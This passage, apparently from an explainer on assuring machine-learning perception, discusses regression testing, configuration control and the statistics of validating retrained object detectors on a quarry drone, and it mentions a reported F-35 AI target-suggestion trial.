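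| Monitor of the network's internal patterns | Rebuild and test again |
| Complete flights | Repeat a sample in simulation and in the air |

The testers can avoid repeating some system tests by measuring the detections that the detector sends to the other programs. For example, earlier tests with true boxes might have shown that the drone keeps its distance when detections disappear for up to 12 frames. That result doesn't depend on the detector's weights, so after retraining, the testers can measure the longest gaps in the new detector's output on recorded video. If these gaps stay within 12 frames, the earlier result still applies to missed detections, but the testers also need a sample of complete flights to look for other changes.

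The engineers also have to know exactly what changed. EASA (2026) warns that learned systems may be sensitive to model updates and includes configuration control in its assurance requirements. For the drone, this means recording the images, labels, settings and code that produced each set of weights. The old weights should stay available so that the quarry can return to them.

A military trial shows how little time there may be to test an updated model. In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that an AI model on an F-35 fighter had suggested potential targets to the pilot during a flight. Defense News quotes Jake Wertz, a company vice president, as saying that engineers can reprogram the model on the ground and have the update ready for the next sortie. This claim about speed doesn't show that an updated model was as reliable as the one before it.

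Suppose engineers have eight hours between two flights and a detector that needs 5 milliseconds per image. They can run 5.76 million images on one computer, enough for the regression comparison, the corruption tests and all 1,024 pixel shifts of 473 trucks. They probably can't photograph several hundred new vehicles, label them and fly a representative set of missions in that time. A fast update is therefore easier to justify if the engineers collected the test images beforehand and kept them away from the developers. If the update is for a new kind of vehicle, they also need at least some independent images of that vehicle.

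Frequent updates also give a bad detector more chances to pass. A detector with a recall of exactly 0.99 has a 5% chance of passing the test of 299 trucks without a miss. If the engineers produce 20 such versions and test each on fresh trucks, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To keep the total chance below 5%, they can limit each version's chance of passing to 0.25% by requiring 597 trucks without a miss. They also have to count the versions that failed, because reporting only the one that passed would make the evidence look stronger than it is.
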